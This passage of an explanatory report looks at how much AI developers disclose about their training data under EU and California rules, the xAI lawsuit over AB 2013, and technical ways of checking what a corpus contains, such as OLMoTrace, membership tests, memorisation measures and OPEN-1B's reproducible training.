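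The list of websites may be the most useful part. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it should contain the top 10 percent of all domains scraped. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer scraped 37.1 million domains, as many as Common Crawl's February 2026 crawl covered, its list would have about 3.7 million names. A newspaper could look for its own domain, but it would not learn which articles the developer had kept or whether copies had come from other sites.

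According to Maynard's *EU AI Act*, models released in the EU since August 2, 2025 need a summary of their training data at release, while developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to publish one. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is no central register, and Maynard notes that each developer publishes its own summary in its own format, so a rightholder has to find them one by one.

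### California's AB 2013

California's law covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to the public in the state, whether free or paid. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to post documentation about their training data on their own websites before releasing a new system or a substantial update. Civil Code section 3111 lists twelve topics for this documentation, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether any of the data is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains personal information. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal agencies.

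The list is long, but the law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define the phrase. An earlier version would have required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators dropped that requirement partly because a company's choice of datasets might itself be a trade secret. ECJ doubts that one summary of all the datasets fits the law's purpose.

AB 2013 also has no penalties of its own. To enforce it, the attorney general would probably have to sue under California's general law against unfair competition. Sokhansanj (2026) reports in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that, as of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor taken action against anyone.

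### What OpenAI's summaries tell a publisher

The table compares what the owner of a gardening website might want to know with the answers in two OpenAI documents. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the EU template. *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs.

| Question | EU summary | California statement |
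| --- | --- | --- |
| Was my website in the corpus? | Names Common Crawl, and otherwise lists types of website | Names no source |
| Which of my articles? | No answer | No answer |
| When did OpenAI collect web text? | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Since about 2018, for all data |
| Did it respect my opt-out? | Describes a policy on robots.txt | Mentions opt-outs for users of its products only |
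| How large is the corpus? | More than 10 trillion tokens of text | "Trillions of tokens" of all kinds |

The EU form asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals" instead of the list the Commission describes. The form also asks whether OpenAI has licensing agreements with rightholders. OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no, explaining that its partnerships may include access to archives as well as the right to show content to users.

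The two starting dates are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI did not exist in March 2013, so the earliest pages must have come from someone else's crawl, probably Common Crawl's. But the EU summary lists only GPTBot as the crawler for that period.

The EU summary still helps the gardener, who can search Common Crawl's public index to check whether the archive ever captured the site. But OpenAI filtered the archive before training and doesn't say which pages it kept.

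Other developers have done no better. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a set of grades from a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, gives DeepSeek-V4's summary two D+ marks and the summary for Microsoft's Phi-4 a D and an F. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first California statements, from OpenAI and Anthropic, stop well short of describing individual datasets.

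Asking a company directly has not worked well either. Researchers at two California universities formally asked OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others for the personal data they held, including any used in training. None of the replies dealt with training, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. A lawsuit can force a company to produce records, as *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did, but the plaintiffs may still struggle to tell whether the records are complete. In another case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge said this seemed "rather fanciful".

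The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412*, introduced in 2025, would have come closer to meeting the gardener's needs. It would have let copyright owners request a list of their works that a developer had used, and sue for at least $1,000 per violation if the developer did not provide one. That December, an OpenAI representative urged state lawmakers not to require this kind of disclosure, according to Wu's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

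### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak, which would violate the First Amendment, that it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, and that its terms are too vague.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That was not enough to suspend the law, because xAI had to show that it would probably win.

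xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The outcome may depend on how strictly the judges test the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state needs a compelling reason and a rule closely fitted to it. Bernal applied an intermediate test. California wants the lenient test that courts use for plain factual statements about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that companies could use a broad ruling for xAI against many other disclosure laws, including ones unrelated to AI.

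### Developers' reasons for secrecy

xAI's main reason is competition. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025) quotes its claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also says that even a partial list would tell rivals what to collect. This is plausible for an unusual source or a carefully tested mixture, but much less so for Common Crawl, which every competitor knows about. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic posted California statements without apparent difficulty. If such general statements satisfy the law, xAI would have to explain why a similar one would cost it a trade secret.

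Developers rarely cite the risk of lawsuits as a reason for withholding details about their training data, but the risk is real. Meta's first Llama paper named Books3 as a source, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* cited the paper in their July 2023 complaint. Meta's report on Llama 2, published later that month, was vaguer about its sources. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, since Meta may have written the report before the complaint was filed. Still, the more a developer discloses, the more evidence it gives to people who might sue. That helps explain why developers withhold this information but doesn't justify it, because people with possible claims need the information to make their case.

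In a June 2026 policy paper, Google argued for rules on "outputs, not inputs", according to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026). Under its proposal, the law would address harmful results rather than training, and copyright disputes would be about whether a particular output copies a particular work. This would cover a chatbot that recites a news article, but it would not help an author whose book a developer downloaded from a pirate site, because the model's answers don't show how the developer got its copy.

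The third reason is safety. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited both competition and safety as reasons for not describing how the company built the dataset. One worry is that someone who knows which websites a developer relies on could plant harmful text there. But secrecy can also hide such text once it is in the dataset. AI researchers supporting California told the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

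A developer with a real security concern could let an independent auditor inspect the corpus in confidence. None of the 41 releases in the October audit received the point for naming an outside party with direct access to the data, though anyone can download the corpora of the fully open models.

### OLMoTrace: searching an open corpus

When a corpus is public, people can look for the source of a model's words. OLMoTrace, a tool that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at AI2 released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It searches about 4.6 trillion tokens of training text in a few seconds:

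1. An index of the whole corpus lets the software find any exact sequence of words almost instantly.
2. The software looks for the longest stretches of the model's answer that also occur word for word in the corpus.
3. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, since a match on a phrase like "at the end of the day" means little.
4. It fetches documents that contain them and puts the ones most relevant to the answer first.

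OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, so it misses a source whose facts the model has reworded. Suppose an OLMo model wrote that Harrow Point lighthouse was dark after 1962, and that its first keeper was "the only woman to hold the post on that coast". The tool could find the quoted phrase in the local-history wiki from the earlier example, but might miss the newspaper that supplied the date. If the developer had trained only on the model-rewritten passage, the search would find that passage but not the sources behind it.

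A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The same sentence may appear in hundreds of documents, or the model might have produced it without any of them. Liu and colleagues warn users against reading the results as causes or citations. A match is still good evidence that the text was in the corpus, which is what a rightholder usually wants to know first. But someone with a complaint about a closed model cannot run the search.

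### Testing whether a text was in the corpus

Researchers who cannot see a corpus have tried to infer its contents from how well the model predicts a given text. These membership tests rely on the fact that training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text. If a passage is unusually easy for the model to predict, the model may have been trained on it, but the passage may also be easy to predict because the writing is conventional or because it quotes something famous.

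Researchers often score such a test by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the corpus. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several tests on the Pythia models, whose corpus is public, so they knew which texts it contained. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. One reason is that a model usually sees each text only once or a few times among billions of others, so a single text has little effect on it. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues used a method that needs much more computation, because it involves training many comparison models, and still scored below 0.7 under realistic conditions.

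Some earlier tests seemed to work much better because of how their designers chose the examples. In one popular benchmark, the training texts were old Wikipedia articles and the texts not used in training were articles about recent events, so a test could succeed by telling old from new. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed in 2024 that simple rules that did not use the model at all beat the published tests on eight such benchmarks.

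Even a moderately good test for training data can mislead a publisher. Suppose it flags 20 percent of the articles a model trained on and 5 percent of those it didn't. If the model trained on 100 of a magazine's 1,000 articles, the test will flag 20 of those and 45 of the other 900, so more than two thirds of the flags will be wrong.

Nobody knows the false-positive rate for a commercial model. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out in another 2024 paper that measuring it would require a version of the model trained on everything except the disputed text. They recommend that owners prepare a test in advance. For example, a publisher could write 1,000 similar nonsense sentences and put one, picked at random, on its website. A model that wasn't trained on that sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of rating it the most probable of the 1,000. This won't help with text published years ago,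 and the developer's filters may remove the sentence before training.

### Measuring memorised books

A long passage that a model can reproduce word for word is much stronger evidence. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper, Mark Lemley (co-author of *Fair Learning*) and colleagues measured how much open-weight models had memorised of various books. They split each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was above one half.

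This threshold is demanding because the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens. To reach 50 percent, the model has to give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6 percent, since 0.986^50 is about 0.5. If it gave each token a probability of 30 percent, which is already a good guess, it would produce the passage less than once in a trillion trillion attempts. A high score on a distinctive passage is therefore almost never a coincidence.

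By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, compared with 4.4 percent for the largest model in the first Llama family. Llama 3.1 had memorised 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. This fits the experts' findings in *Kadrey*.

A book with a low score may still have been in the corpus, since models don't memorise most of what they train on. They memorise more of a text if it appears many times, so the test works best for famous books, whose owners need the least help finding evidence. A high score doesn't show where the text came from. People quote *Harry Potter* all over the web, and although scattered quotations could hardly account for 42 percent of the book, the model could have trained on either a purchased copy or one from a pirate site.

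### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has treated memorisation as a form of copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, only what they have learned from the corpus as a whole, and that users are responsible for what they ask the chatbot to write.

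On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA. It compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the model had to contain them in some form. The court found that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the model holds the words only as numbers that make certain sequences likely. It found that the answers also infringed copyright, and held OpenAI responsible for them because the requests had been so simple. The ruling was open to appeal.

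The court also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining does not cover memorised lyrics, because retaining them goes beyond analysis. A developer relying on the exception in Germany would therefore have to consider both what its model has memorised and whether the owner had opted out.

A week earlier the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it had trained on, because the model did not store them. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the courts applied different laws and considered different evidence. The photo agency Getty had not claimed that the model contained its pictures, while GEMA had answers that matched the lyrics.

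GEMA could win without seeing OpenAI's corpus, but only because its songs are famous. The lyrics to a hit appear on hundreds of websites, and this repetition makes a model more likely to memorise them. ChatGPT might get every line of an obscure song wrong, even if OpenAI trained on the lyrics.

### OPEN-1B: a training run that others can repeat

Even when a developer publishes its corpus, outsiders have to trust that it trained the model on that corpus and nothing else. They cannot confirm this by repeating the training, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. Different chips add in different orders, so two runs of the same recipe on the same data produce slightly different models. Outsiders cannot tell these differences from the effect of a few undisclosed documents.

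In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a model from the company Gensyn that avoids this problem. Their software fixes the order of every calculation and every document, so a graphics chip and an ordinary laptop get exactly the same result. They published the corpus, the code, a copy of the model from every 100 steps of training, and a hash for each step. A hash is a short code computed from the model's full state, and practically any change to the model would change it. An auditor can repeat a step and compare the hashes. If they match, that step used only the published text.

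The training took 80,957 steps and about four weeks on 48 high-end chips. Repeating it on one chip would take more than three years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check a few steps each. The proof is incomplete until they have checked every step. If 1,000 volunteers each checked a different step, they would cover 1.2 percent of the run and probably miss a single dishonest step.

The method's software also ran about five times slower than a standard setup on the same machines. OPEN-1B is tiny by current standards, with 1.6 billion parameters and 400 billion training tokens. It averaged 25.4 on a set of tests where OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size trained on ten times as much text, averaged 31.9. Nobody has shown that the method would be affordable for a leading commercial model.

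These records are much more useful to a rightholder than any summary. The corpus holds 450.5 billion tokens, but training stopped at 400 billion, so about one document in nine was never used. Because the order is fixed, the gardener could search the corpus for an article and find out whether the model trained on it, and at which step.

An auditor could use the records to repeat every step and match every hash, but the records don't show whether the people who wrote the web pages agreed to this use. Donaghy and colleagues describe their four sources as "permissively licensed", but 80 percent of the tokens come from DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, two filtered versions of Common Crawl. As with the original FineWeb, the licence covers the collection and not the pages in it. Only the computer code, 12 percent of the total, went through a filter for permissive licences on individual files.

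*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a fuller record, in which developers log how they collected each part of a corpus, its licence and any restrictions, who approved the training, and any exceptions for particular sources. Such a log could still contain false licence labels. Repeating the calculations would not reveal them, so someone would have to check with the people who wrote the text.
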